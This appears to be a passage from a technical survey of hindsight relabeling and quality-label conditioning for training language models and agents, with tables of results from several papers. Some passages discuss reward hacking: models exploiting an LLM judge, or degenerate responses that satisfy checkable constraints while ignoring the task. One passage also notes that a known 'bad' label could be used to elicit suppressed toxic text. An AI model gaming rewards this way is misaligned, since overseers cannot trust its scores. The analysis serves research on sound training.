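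But HIR, as the main text describes it, also differs from filtering in its entropy loss, label smoothing and relabeling of partial answers. Zhang and colleagues removed these three one at a time on three tasks. The last row repeats the filtering results for comparison.

| Version | Geometric shapes | Tracking 3 objects | Logical deduction, 3 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
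| Without partial answers | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without entropy loss | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Correct answers only | 66.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

On logical deduction, removing any one of the three components makes HIR do worse than filtering, even though it still trains on all the failures. Training on failures is therefore not enough on its own to beat filtering. Without label smoothing, HIR does worse on this task than the untrained model, which got 33.3%. Without the entropy loss, it also falls well below filtering on geometric shapes.

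Testing whether the wrong answers contribute anything would require removing either them or the contrastive loss while keeping the rest of HIR. None of the ablations does this. The filtering baseline might come close, because an appendix says it shares HIR's code and settings and that the filter is the "only difference". If that is true, the baseline also had the entropy loss and label smoothing, and the 11-point gap would be better evidence that wrong answers are useful. The main text, however, describes the baseline as plain imitation of correct answers. Even if the appendix is right, there are no repeated runs, and the most lopsided results come from the two erratic tracking tasks. It is plausible that the wrong answers helped, but the experiments don't establish it.

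On word sorting, HIR and filtering both scored 3.4%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trained on the correctly sorted lists, scored 24.7%. This fits the idea that a model learns less from a failure when there are many possible answers.

### A good and a bad answer in one text

*Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) uses human preferences instead of known solutions. Each example has a prompt, two outputs and a person's verdict on which is better. The method joins both outputs into one training text, with a phrase before each output that states its quality. The text might contain the question, "a bad answer is", the worse answer, "a good answer is" and finally the better answer. The phrases come from templates that vary the wording and the order.

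The model learns to predict the outputs but not the phrases. When the better answer comes second, the model learns to write it with the worse one in its context, so it can learn from the difference between them. HIR relies only on its contrastive loss to learn from such differences. Liu and colleagues describe HIR as a special case of their method with a chain of length one.

Since the two outputs are often similar, the model could do well by copying most of the first one. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hide up to 5% of the preceding tokens during training. They also mix in ordinary pretraining text to preserve the model's general abilities. When the trained model is used, the prompt contains only a "good" phrase, with no bad example.

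They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on three datasets of human comparisons. Then 75 people compared its outputs with those of models trained in other ways. The table shows how often these people preferred each model's outputs, averaged over the criteria they judged. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Summaries: Chain of Hindsight | Summaries: alternative | Dialogue: Chain of Hindsight | Dialogue: alternative |
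|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred outputs only | 44.0% | 28.2% | 39.4% | 19.1% |
| One quality label per output | 42.3% | 29.6% | 36.8% | 22.1% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 45.3% | 30.8% | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The second alternative, the single-label model, is close to HIR without its additional losses. Each output gets its own label, so the model never has two outputs to compare. It differs from the first alternative, which trains on preferred outputs alone, mainly in keeping the worse outputs. Comparing the two is therefore a simpler test of whether labeled failures help than any of the HIR experiments. Chain of Hindsight beat the single-label model by a smaller margin than it beat the preferred-only model, and the single-label model was better than the preferred-only model at identifying which of two dialogues people had preferred. Both results suggest that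 labeled failures help modestly. But the evaluators never compared these two models directly, and training on dispreferred dialogues might help a model recognize them without helping it write better ones.

Using varied phrases instead of plain "good" and "bad" as labels made little difference. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, people preferred the summaries from the varied version 15% of the time and those from the plain version 11%, with ties in the other 74%. Model size mattered more. Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning on small models and overtook the alternatives only as the models grew. This would make sense if the method depends on how well the model already understands the labels.

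### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) applies the labels during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. People wrote most of that text, so there is no failed attempt by the model and no original instruction to replace, but the labels work the same way. An automatic scorer rates every sentence or line of code, and the trainer puts a "good" token before those that score above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. About 1% of sentences get no token. When the model is used, the prompt begins with the "good" token.

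Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and following the standard style guide for Python code. For offensive text, a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a sample is toxic was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the labels.

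They also compared labeling with filtering, which discards the low-scoring documents and repeats the rest until the model has trained on the same number of tokens. Filtering reduced unwanted text about as well as labeling did, and it did better on code style. But for personal information and code style, it reduced general ability more than any other method they tried. They measured general ability by how far the model's predictions were from those of a much larger model, GPT-3 or its relative for code, and they acknowledge that this measure favors models trained in the ordinary way. On a test of writing working programs, filtering did better than labeling.

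So keeping bad text in these experiments helped mostly because the model could learn other things from it, such as vocabulary, facts and syntax. In HIR, by contrast, the failures are supposed to teach the model which answers to avoid. When a wrong answer to a puzzle is a single letter, the model has nothing else to learn from it.

The labels worked better the earlier they began. For personal information, where a lower score is better, the model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. Korbak and colleagues also had another language model search for prompts that would provoke unwanted text. After ten rounds, the model trained with labels produced up to ten times less of it than the ordinary model on two of the three aims, but the scores kept rising each round without leveling off.

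### Asking for the bad label

All three methods train the model to produce bad outputs after the bad label, but none of the three teams reports what happens when someone prompts the model with that label. Zhang and colleagues give no results for the instruction "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". Liu and colleagues asked their model to improve on its own summary twice in a row. It succeeded and the model trained with reinforcement learning did not, but the team never asked for a worse summary.

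Korbak and colleagues set the probability of the "bad" token to zero whenever the model generated text. The model had learned to predict the labels along with the text, so it could otherwise have written "bad" in the middle of a passage and continued with text that fit that label.

The missing test would have been informative, especially for HIR. If accuracy were high under "correct" and close to zero under "wrong", the model would have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones and to use the label to choose between them. If accuracy were the same under both, the model would not be using the label, and its training on wrong answers would be counteracting its training on correct ones. For toxic text, the test would also show how easily a user who knows the label could get the model to produce what training was meant to suppress.

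### What came after

Researchers have since used quality labels to train much larger models. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, used a language model to rate documents on a five-level scale and write a short critique of each. They put either the rating or the critique in front of the document during training. A model of 7.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with ratings on only part of the data, averaged 48.7% on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1% for a model trained without ratings. Both models had the same choice of prompts at test time, so prompting alone doesn't explain the difference.

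In the experiments where Cui and colleagues continued training an existing model, they also tested it without a label in the prompt. It then did about as well as a model trained on unlabeled data. The improvement appeared only when the prompt included a label, which is strong evidence that the model had tied the better behavior to the label.

When Cui and colleagues applied the labels during supervised fine-tuning, the gain was only about one to two points. They attributed this to the careful selection of fine-tuning data, which leaves little difference in quality for the labels to mark. In further training on a general mix of text, critiques did better than ratings on average (55.7% against 53.1%), but worse on one of the two math benchmarks.

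Other methods condition the model on the feedback itself. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes training a policy on responses paired with written feedback, first from a fixed dataset and then from the policy's own new outputs. According to the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained on critiques may learn to follow even the incorrect ones.

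A label can also work without anyone judging quality. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the label is the text's source. Prompting the trained model with the web address of the English Wikipedia made its output less toxic, by the measure Korbak and colleagues had used. The same prompt also reduced toxicity in an ordinary model trained without source labels, but by less.

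*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) further supports keeping bad text in pretraining. The team trained models of about a billion parameters on varying shares of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output at first, but their toxicity was easier to remove afterwards, with less damage to other abilities. These models also represented toxicity more separately from other concepts.

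Whether a model's own wrong answers help seems to depend on which ones the trainer uses. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reports that wrong solutions with coherent reasoning and subtle errors improved three models across seven benchmarks, while simpler ways of using wrong solutions often produced worse models than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) compares fine-tuning on only wrong solutions with fine-tuning on only correct ones, and finds that training on wrong reasoning can improve performance on subjects outside the training data. The wrong solutions in both papers contain whole chains of reasoning, much of which may be sound, whereas HIR's wrong answers were mostly single letters.

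Some methods use the bad label itself. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), the trainer inserts a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text. When the model generates text, a search procedure steers away from continuations that make the tag likely. In *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the model reads its own first solution and writes an instruction that would induce flawed reasoning, which then shows the model what to avoid. Another method uses prompts that request misbehavior during training so that the model behaves better without them. It depends on the same separation between contexts that the three teams of 2023 did not test.

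## Rewriting a task to what a program, proof or response satisfied

Labeling a failed output "wrong" leaves out whatever it did achieve. If the output is a program, the trainer can run it to find out exactly what it achieved. A failed proof search also leaves usable results, because every statement derived along the way follows from the assumptions. If an instruction lists its requirements one by one, the trainer can check each one and keep only those that the response met.

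### A wrong program solves a different puzzle

*CodeIt* (Butt, Manczak and colleagues, 2024) relabeled programs for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about colored grids. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. CodeIt's model writes the rule as a program.

Suppose the grids are single rows and the rule is to reverse the row. The model writes a program that swaps the first and last cells.

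| Input | Target | What the program returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 | 3 2 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 4 3 2 1 | 4 2 3 1 |

The program fails the puzzle, but replacing the targets with the right-hand column gives a new puzzle that it solves. The label can't be false, because the program produced those outputs.

The method repeats this on a large scale:

1. The trainer fine-tunes a language model with 220 million parameters on human-written solutions to ARC's 400 training puzzles and on random variations of those solutions. The programs use a small language designed for ARC, with functions such as mirroring a grid.
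2. The model writes up to 24 programs for each of the 400 evaluation puzzles.
3. The trainer runs every program on the puzzle's example inputs, discards those that are invalid or too slow, and stores the rest in a buffer with their inputs and actual outputs.
4. The model trains on 90,000 examples from the buffer and 10,000 from the initial data, and the loop returns to the second step.

Most of the relabeled puzzles don't resemble real ones, so training on them could make the model forget the few programs that solved real puzzles. Butt and colleagues therefore sample an example more often when its program matched more of the original targets. The swapping program matched one of two targets, so it gets half the priority of a full solution.

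After 100 rounds the method had solved 59 of the 400 evaluation puzzles, which was the best published result at the time and is now of historical interest. The comparisons with reduced versions are more useful:

| Version | Solved at any point | Solved by the model's latest programs |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59 | 49 |
| Without prioritization | 58 | 38 |
| Without relabeling or prioritization | 42 | 24 |

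The last two rows differ only in relabeling, which added 16 solved puzzles. Prioritization barely changed how many solutions the search found, but it helped the model retain them. The random variations in the initial data mattered more than relabeling, since the method solved only 20 puzzles without them.

### Which wrong programs are worth keeping

Even a program that always returns a blank grid solves a puzzle, one where every output is blank. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) tested how much the choice of training programs matters. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on up to 50 ordinary Python programs per puzzle, chosen in different ways, and then had it write 3,000 programs for each of the 400 training puzzles.

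| Fine-tuning data | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| Correct programs only | 34.7% |
| Random programs, relabeled | 32.4% |
| The 50 best programs, relabeled | 34.3% |
| The 25 best and 25 worst, relabeled | 36.5% |

Relabeling is not always better than filtering out failures, even when every label is correct. Relabeling random programs did worse than filtering, even though it provided examples for every puzzle and filtering provided them only for puzzles the model had already solved. The mixture of best and worst programs beat filtering by only about seven puzzles, and the paper gives no measure of variation between runs.

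Relabeling also works on puzzles with unknown answers. Pourcel and colleagues continued training on the test puzzles, using the programs that best matched the given examples. This added roughly 3 to 5 percentage points. The full system, which also learns to repair its own programs, solved 52% of the public test puzzles when it pooled solutions from five models.

They also measured how much the programs for each puzzle differed from one another. Variety kept falling for solved puzzles but leveled off for unsolved ones after an initial drop. They think relabeling is the likely reason, though they didn't check by running a version without it.

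### Theorems found on the way to another theorem

*Proving Theorems using Incremental Learning and Hindsight Experience Replay* (Aygün, Orseau and colleagues, 2021) used the same idea to train a theorem prover. The prover works by contradiction, adding the negation of the conjecture to the axioms and combining statements until two contradict each other.

Suppose the axioms are that a parent of a parent is a grandparent, that Alice is a parent of Bob, and that Bob is a parent of Charlie. The conjecture is that Alice is a grandparent of Dana, which doesn't follow. The search fails, but it derives two other statements on the way:

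- If Bob is a parent of someone, Alice is a grandparent of that person.
- Alice is a grandparent of Charlie.

The last of these is now a theorem, and the steps leading to it are its proof. In general, if a search that starts from statements $C$ derives a statement $D$, then $C$ together with "not $D$" is contradictory, which is what a proof of $D$ from $C$ has to show. $C$ includes the negation of the original conjecture, so some of these theorems hold only under that assumption. The relabeled problem keeps the assumption, so it remains correct.

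The training examples teach a network to predict whether a statement will be part of the proof of a given goal. For the goal about Charlie, the statement about Bob's children is a positive example. "If Charlie is a parent of someone, Bob is a grandparent of that person" is also true, and the search could have derived it, but it's a negative example because the proof doesn't need it. This removes the detours that a network would copy if it were trained to imitate whole attempts.

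A single search can derive thousands of statements, each of which can serve as a goal. Aygün and colleagues sample from them and favor short ones, because the prover is searching for a contradiction, which is represented by the empty statement, the shortest possible.

Training used 1,116 conjectures from 20 areas and no example proofs. The basic prover proved 490 of the conjectures. It proved 753 with a network that learned only from successful proofs, and 949 with relabeling. E, a prover whose search rules were hand-tuned over two decades, proved 935 within an hour per conjecture and 972 within seven days.

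Relabeling made no difference in 12 of the 20 areas, often because the prover proved every problem there without it. Two-thirds of the gain came from two sets of problems about algebraic fields, where the number proved rose from 20 to 152 out of 278. Relabeling should help most on these sets because successful proofs were so rare.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that also generates the conjectures it tries to prove, starting with only axioms and a randomly initialized network. Early on, it proves only 10–20% of them. A typical false conjecture is 2 + 1 = 0, and the failed search for a proof may still prove 2 + 1 = 3. The system then uses the relabeled theorem to train both proving and conjecturing. It first deletes every proof step the new theorem doesn't need. It also skips theorems it has already seen, because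 facts such as 0 = 0 would otherwise dominate the data.

The system kept producing conjectures that challenged it when relabeling was used, but without relabeling its conjectures gradually became too easy. Some of the challenging conjectures were harder only because they were longer. In group theory, for example, the conjecture with the longest proof was essentially a simple equation padded with multiplications by the identity element.

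More recent provers are large language models that write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. *MathAdv* (2026) finds that some of their failed proofs establish only a weaker statement than requested. These proofs would suit relabeling well. Others rely on library results that don't exist, and a checker can't certify anything that depends on those results.

### Five requirements, three met

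Many everyday requests to a language model contain parts that a program can check, such as a required length. When a response misses the requested length, *LARFT* (2026) reuses it to train the model on the easier task of recognizing how long its own output is.

Hindsight instruction Replay, the deletion method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Replay Failures as Successes*, handles many requirements at once. Programs check the "hard" requirements, such as word counts, and another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, judges the "soft" ones, such as tone. Suppose the task is to write a notice about a library's new opening hours, with five requirements:

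1. Use at most 40 words.
2. Include the word "Saturday".
3. Write exactly two sentences.
4. End with a question.
5. Use a formal tone.

The model writes:

> Hey folks, from May the library opens at 9 on weekdays and at 10 on Saturday. Come by and grab a book.

This meets the first three requirements and misses the last two. If only complete success counts, the reward is the product of the five checks, $1 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0 \times 0 = 0$. Hindsight instruction Replay deletes the last two requirements from the original instruction $q$ to get a shorter one, $q'$. The reward under $q'$ is $1 \times 1 \times 1 = 1$.

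Deletion is a cautious way to relabel. Changing "formal" to "informal" would have described the response more fully. But deletion keeps only what someone asked for, so it never produces a request that no user would make, like HIR's "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".

### What an average score leaves out

A common alternative is to reward the share of requirements met, here 0.6. Now take a second response:

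The library's opening hours will change in May. It will open at nine on weekdays and ten on weekends.

It is short and formal and ends with a question, but it has three sentences and never mentions Saturday. Its reward is also 0.6, even though the two responses failed in completely different ways.

Unequal scores can also produce misleading updates. A third response that misses only "Saturday" scores 0.8, which puts the notice that begins "Hey folks" below average. The update therefore makes that whole notice less likely, including the word "Saturday", which it got right.

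However, the problem is mostly noise. If two responses are otherwise equally good, the one that mentions Saturday scores 0.2 higher, so over many samples the average reward is higher for responses that include the word. Shortened instructions can provide the same information from fewer responses, because the text of $q'$ includes only the requirements that were met.

### Choosing which failures to replay

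For each instruction, the model writes six responses, and the method replays two of the failed ones. It picks those with the highest score

$$F(y) = F_{\text{div}}(y) + \lambda F_{\text{int}}(y),$$

where $F_{\text{int}}$ is the share of requirements the response met. $F_{\text{div}}$ is its entropy, which is high when the model was undecided between many possible tokens. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step. Early in training the method thus prefers varied responses, and later it prefers nearly complete ones.

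Taken literally, the formula makes this switch quite abrupt. The entropy is a sum over all tokens, so a response of 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 gets 50 points for diversity, while completeness can add at most 2 at the start. Completeness can't add 50 points until about 66 steps have passed. Until then, the method favors uncertain responses and, because of the sum, long ones.

### A preference between instructions

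The original pairs stay in the training data with their rewards of 0. In the library example, suppose all six responses fail and the method replays two of them. Without replay, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing. Replay adds two rewards of 1 to the six 0s, which makes the average 0.25. If the trainer subtracts this average, the replayed pairs get +0.75 and the original pairs get −0.25.

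The notice that begins "Hey folks" therefore appears twice, once with a positive weight under the shortened instruction and once with a negative weight under the original. Zhang and colleagues express the whole objective in this form:

$$\underbrace{\alpha_1 \pi(y^w \mid q) - \beta_1 \pi(y^l \mid q)}_{\text{between responses}} + \underbrace{\alpha_2 \pi(y^r \mid q') - \beta_2 \pi(y^r \mid q)}_{\text{between instructions}}$$

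All four coefficients are positive. The first half is ordinary preference learning, which makes successful responses $y^w$ more likely than failed ones $y^l$ under the same instruction. The second half makes the same replayed response $y^r$ more likely under $q'$ than under $q$. Those two instructions differ only in "End with a question" and "Use a formal tone", so the model can satisfy this preference only if its probabilities depend on those words. The rewards alone produce this comparison across instructions, whereas HIR needed a separate contrastive loss for it.

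The formula describes what the training rewards but doesn't guarantee better results. Its derivation leaves out the algorithm's limits on large updates. It also keeps a factor that should have cancelled when the probability ratio changed the distribution of responses. This extra factor affects how strongly each response counts, but not whether the update raises or lowers its probability.

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this effect inside the trained models. In the examples they show, a model trained with replay attended more to words such as "capital letters" in the instruction than a model trained on the average reward did. That fits the explanation, but a few examples can't establish it.

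### A ratio across two instructions

The training algorithm reuses responses from a slightly older version of the model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it weights each token by how much its probability has changed. For a replayed response, the ratio also changes the instruction:

$$\rho'_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q', y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})}.$$

An ordinary ratio is exactly 1 before the first update because the two models are still the same, but the replay ratio isn't. If "Hey" has a probability of 0.01 when the instruction asks for a formal tone and 0.05 when it doesn't, its ratio is 5 before any learning has happened. The word "library" might have a probability of about 0.6 under both instructions, for a ratio near 1.

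The algorithm clips the ratio, so a token with a positive weight contributes nothing to the update when its ratio is above a limit (often about 1.2). This would exclude "Hey" but not "library". Clipping is sensible here because the model already gives "Hey" very different probabilities under the two instructions. But it also means that replay does little to reinforce the words most affected by the deleted requirements.

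Zhang and colleagues found that their method clipped more tokens than training on the average reward did, yet learned faster. They suggest that the clipped tokens are mostly uninformative connecting words. The formula gives no reason to expect this, and "Hey" would be a counterexample.

Like the ratio that Xu and colleagues used for robots, this ratio ignores whether the model would have written the preceding text under $q'$. It also doesn't correct for the relabeler choosing $q'$ after seeing the response. Every response replayed under a shortened instruction misses the deleted requirements, even though a formal notice ending with a question would have satisfied the shorter instruction just as well.

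Deleting a requirement hardly matters if it only asked for a question at the end. But if the deleted requirement is "avoid spelling mistakes", replay rewards misspelled text under an instruction that doesn't mention spelling. The model could learn that spelling matters only when a user brings it up. The paper's instruction-following benchmarks wouldn't reveal this because they score only stated requirements.

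### Results on seven benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built a training set of 16,969 instructions with at least five requirements each, about 62% of them hard. They trained three small models and compared their method with four alternatives:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* imitates responses written by GPT-5.
- *Direct preference optimization* trains the model to prefer GPT-5's responses to those of a 7-billion-parameter model.
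- *All-or-nothing reward* is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 only if a response meets every requirement.
- *Average reward* is reinforcement learning with the share of requirements met.

On each benchmark, a response counted as correct only if it met every requirement. This table shows each method's average score over the seven benchmarks. "Random replay" is Hindsight instruction Replay with randomly chosen responses.

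| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.8% | 52.5% | 61.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 47.3% | 54.6% | 61.6% |
| Direct preference optimization | 46.9% | 53.4% | 62.1% |
| All-or-nothing reward | 50.7% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Average reward | 51.4% | 58.3% | 66.6% |
| Random replay | 53.2% | 60.9% | 68.0% |
| Hindsight instruction Replay | 55.0% | 61.9% | 69.0% |

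Replay added 2.4 to 3.6 points to the best alternative. At least half of that gain remained with randomly selected responses, so selection helps, but replay itself matters more. The starting value of $\lambda$ made little difference unless it was very small or very large.

Every reinforcement learning method is listed with eight samples per instruction, so the gain didn't come from extra sampling. In Hindsight instruction Replay, two of the eight appear to be replays, which require no new generation.

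Some of the scores should be read with caution. The largest improvement was on MulDimIF, where the Llama model went from 35.8% to 84.9%, but the training set drew on data from the same source. IFBench is a better test of generalization because its designers kept its types of requirements separate from earlier ones. There, the three models scored 3.6 to 4.2 points higher with replay than with the average reward. Qwen3-4B reached 40.5%, slightly above the 39.5% of GPT-4.1, a much larger model that hadn't trained on this data.

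DeepSeek-V3.1 judged soft requirements in both training and evaluation. If a model learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its scores would rise without its responses getting better. This can't explain the gains on IFEval and IFBench, where programs check the responses. Zhang and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each model, which reduces the noise in the scores but doesn't show how much results would vary if they repeated the training.

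### Whether the model gets better only at easier instructions

A shortened instruction is easier than the original, so a model could learn to handle three requirements and still fail at five. The benchmark scores are good evidence against this, since they count only complete success. Zhang and colleagues also gave Qwen3-4B several attempts per instruction and counted how often at least one succeeded. Replay stayed ahead of the average reward as the number of attempts grew, which suggests that replay did more than increase the frequency of responses the model could already produce.

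The two library notices show how this could work. Replaying the informal one gives the model a successful example of mentioning Saturday in two sentences, and replaying the formal one gives it an example of a polite closing question. Together they cover all five requirements, though neither does alone. The model still has to combine them, and it earns the reward for the original instruction when it does.

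This fails when a model never meets some requirement. If no response ends with a question, every replay deletes that requirement, and the model never gets a positive example of it. It learns only that its usual endings receive less reward when the instruction asks for a question. Competing requirements cause a similar problem. If the notice also had to list the hours for all seven days, the model might alternate between short notices and complete ones. Replay would reward both, each under an instruction that omitted the other requirement.

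The method limits the drift toward easy instructions because only a quarter of the training pairs are replays and the growing weight on completeness favors responses that miss very little. Agent data have no such built-in limit and can fill up with easy tasks.

The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from hindsight and how much from mixing in shorter instructions. To measure this, the trainer could run a baseline that deletes random requirements before the model responds, which would provide easier instructions without relabeling. Pairing these instructions with the original failures would also help test whether the preference between instructions matters as much as the theory suggests.

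### A response that meets every requirement and is still useless

The reward in Hindsight instruction Replay covers the listed requirements but not the task itself. The text "Saturday. Saturday." therefore earns a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction, just as "la la la" would pass as a poem without an e. Even a response that meets none of the requirements would earn 1 if the method replayed it, because the shortened instruction would contain no requirements. The preference for complete responses makes this unlikely later in training, but that preference is weak early on.

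Rewards based on checkable requirements have this weakness even without relabeling. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) argues that to follow an instruction, a response must both give a substantive answer, which is a matter of quality, and satisfy the stated constraints. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) warn that training on simple checkable constraints can push a model away from the main task. They found that this happened much less with a training set that also covers the main task than with IFTrain, one of the sources of Zhang and colleagues' data.

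Zhang and colleagues combined IFTrain with other data and with soft requirements, some of which concern content, so their models may be less affected. They report that responses didn't get longer and scores on three tests of math, science and general knowledge changed by less than three points. Neither result measures whether the responses became better or worse answers to the task. A simple safeguard would be to add "carries out the task" to every list of requirements and discard any response that fails it, so that the relabeler can never delete that requirement.

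## Relabeling the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent works over many steps instead of writing a single response. It reads an instruction and an observation, writes an action such as "go to fridge 1", reads the result and writes the next action. Each observation shows only part of the environment. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent must open a closed cabinet to see what it contains. A run there can last 40 steps, so an agent that fails at its chore may have completed others, and many of its actions may not have helped with any chore. The relabeler has to decide both what the run achieved and which actions are worth copying.

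Relabeling is still easier than being the agent. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spinning Straw into Gold* that the agent has to predict what an action will do, while the relabeler can read what it did. When they had Llama-3.3-70B do the chores without fine-tuning, it completed 34% in rooms from the training set and 21% in new rooms. As a relabeler, the same model got 180 of 200 sampled labels right.

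### A mug in the fridge

Their method, Hindsight Supervised Learning, starts with a small agent (Llama-3.2-1B) that has already learned from expert demonstrations. It then repeats these steps:

1. The agent attempts 18 instructions from the training set.
2. The relabeler reads each run and lists every goal that the agent achieved. If there are none, the trainer discards the run.
3. For each goal, the trainer cuts the run at the step where the agent achieved it and attaches the goal as the hindsight instruction.
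4. The relabeler marks each action in the shortened run as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
5. The trainer adds these examples to a buffer of 100, which drops the oldest ones, and trains the agent on a sample of them together with expert demonstrations.

In the paper's example, an agent is told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. The agent goes to the microwave, later takes a mug from the coffee machine, and puts the mug in the fridge. It fails the instruction but achieves "put a mug in a fridge", which becomes the new label.

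ALFWorld has only six types of goal: putting an object somewhere, doing so after cleaning, heating or cooling it, putting two objects somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The relabeler's prompt lists all six and requires the relabeler to record, after every step, where the agent is, what it is carrying and whether the action had any effect. The record is meant to stop the relabeler from treating actions that the environment rejected as successful.

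Successful runs are relabeled too. When an agent correctly puts two mugs on a desk, the first part of its run becomes an example of putting one mug on a desk.

### Leaving the detours out of the loss

Going to the microwave did nothing to get the mug into the fridge, and an agent fine-tuned on the whole run would copy that detour. Li and colleagues therefore mask the irrelevant actions. With $x'$ for the hindsight instruction, $h_t$ for everything the agent has seen and done before action $a_t$, and $z_t$ for the relevance mark (1 or 0), the loss on a relabeled run of $T$ actions is

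$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{relabeled}} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t, x').$$

An action with $z_t = 0$ adds nothing to the loss, so the agent doesn't learn to produce it. But the action stays in the history $h_t$ of all later steps, so the agent learns to pick up the mug *after* a pointless trip to the microwave and has to generalize to histories without one. Training on these histories could be useful, since a weak agent will often take pointless actions and then need to return to the task.

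The complete loss gives the relabeled examples a weight of 0.3 and the expert demonstrations a weight of 0.7.

A relevance mark can only be yes or no, but Li and colleagues point out that a relevant action can still be inefficient. For example, an agent might buy several items one at a time instead of putting them all in a cart and paying once, and masking would keep all of those purchases.

### Sampling the harder examples more often

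Easy goals turn up in many runs, so a uniform sample from the buffer would consist largely of easy examples. The trainer instead samples each example in proportion to

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant actions and $T$ the total. The fraction $n/T$ measures how direct the run was, and $n$ itself serves as a rough measure of difficulty. With $\alpha = 1$, a 20-step run with 5 relevant actions gets $\frac{5}{20} \times 5 = 1.25$, and an 8-step run with 8 relevant actions gets 8. The experiments used $\alpha = 0.8$, which raises the wandering run's weight to about 1.65.

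Like the sampling weight, the loss penalizes wandering, because it divides by all $T$ actions rather than only the relevant ones. With $\alpha = 1$ and the same average loss per relevant action in both runs, the 8-step run would have about six times the sampling weight of the 20-step run but about 26 times the influence on training.

Counting actions is a crude measure of difficulty. The relabeler's prompt allows early searching to count as relevant, so an agent that opens six drawers before finding a mug could get a higher weight than one that finds it in the first drawer.

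### How much the bound guarantees

Li and colleagues support these choices with an upper bound on the gap between the agent and an expert. The gap is the average difference between their action probabilities in the situations the agent gets into, where 0 means that they always agree and 1 that they never do. The bound adds up three quantities:

- **Error on expert demonstrations:** how poorly the agent imitates the expert.
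- **Error on relabeled examples:** how poorly the agent imitates its own relabeled runs. The bound multiplies this by $2(T-1)$ and by a coverage ratio, which is large if the expert often meets situations that are rare in the relabeled data.
- **Quality of the relabeled examples:** how much their actions differ from what the expert would do, also multiplied by $2(T-1)$.

Weighting is meant to improve coverage, and masking to improve quality. The bound assumes that every combination of situation and instruction the expert could meet also occurs in the relabeled data. If the agent never examines anything under a lamp, for example, the coverage ratio is infinite and the bound is useless.

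Even when the assumption holds, the bound is very loose. The gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is only informative when it is below 1. For runs of 40 steps, $2(T-1)$ is 78, so the relabeled actions would have to differ from the expert's by less than about 1.3% on average. The last step of the proof also drops a constant of 1/4, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1.

A more basic problem is that the proof doesn't need the relabeled examples. An earlier line already bounds the gap using only how far the agent's behavior is from the expert's in situations the expert encounters, which is what training on demonstrations reduces. The proof adds the relabeled data after that, which loosens the bound. Li and colleagues also prove that, of two agents that imitate the expert equally well, the one that better imitates the relabeled runs has the lower bound, but its gap may not be smaller. The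 theory explains the design choices, but the experiments have to show that the method works.

### Large gains on chores, small ones in a shop

Li and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks, including PlanCraft, where the agent must craft an item in a simplified version of Minecraft, and WebShop, where it must buy a product that fits a description. They added relabeling to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the agent to prefer expert demonstrations to its own failures.

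| Training | ALFWorld, known rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own successes | 69.1 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 62.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with relabeling | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO with relabeling | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

The WebShop column is the average reward out of 100, which includes partial credit, and the other columns are success rates in percent. The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over three training runs, while the PlanCraft figures come from only one.

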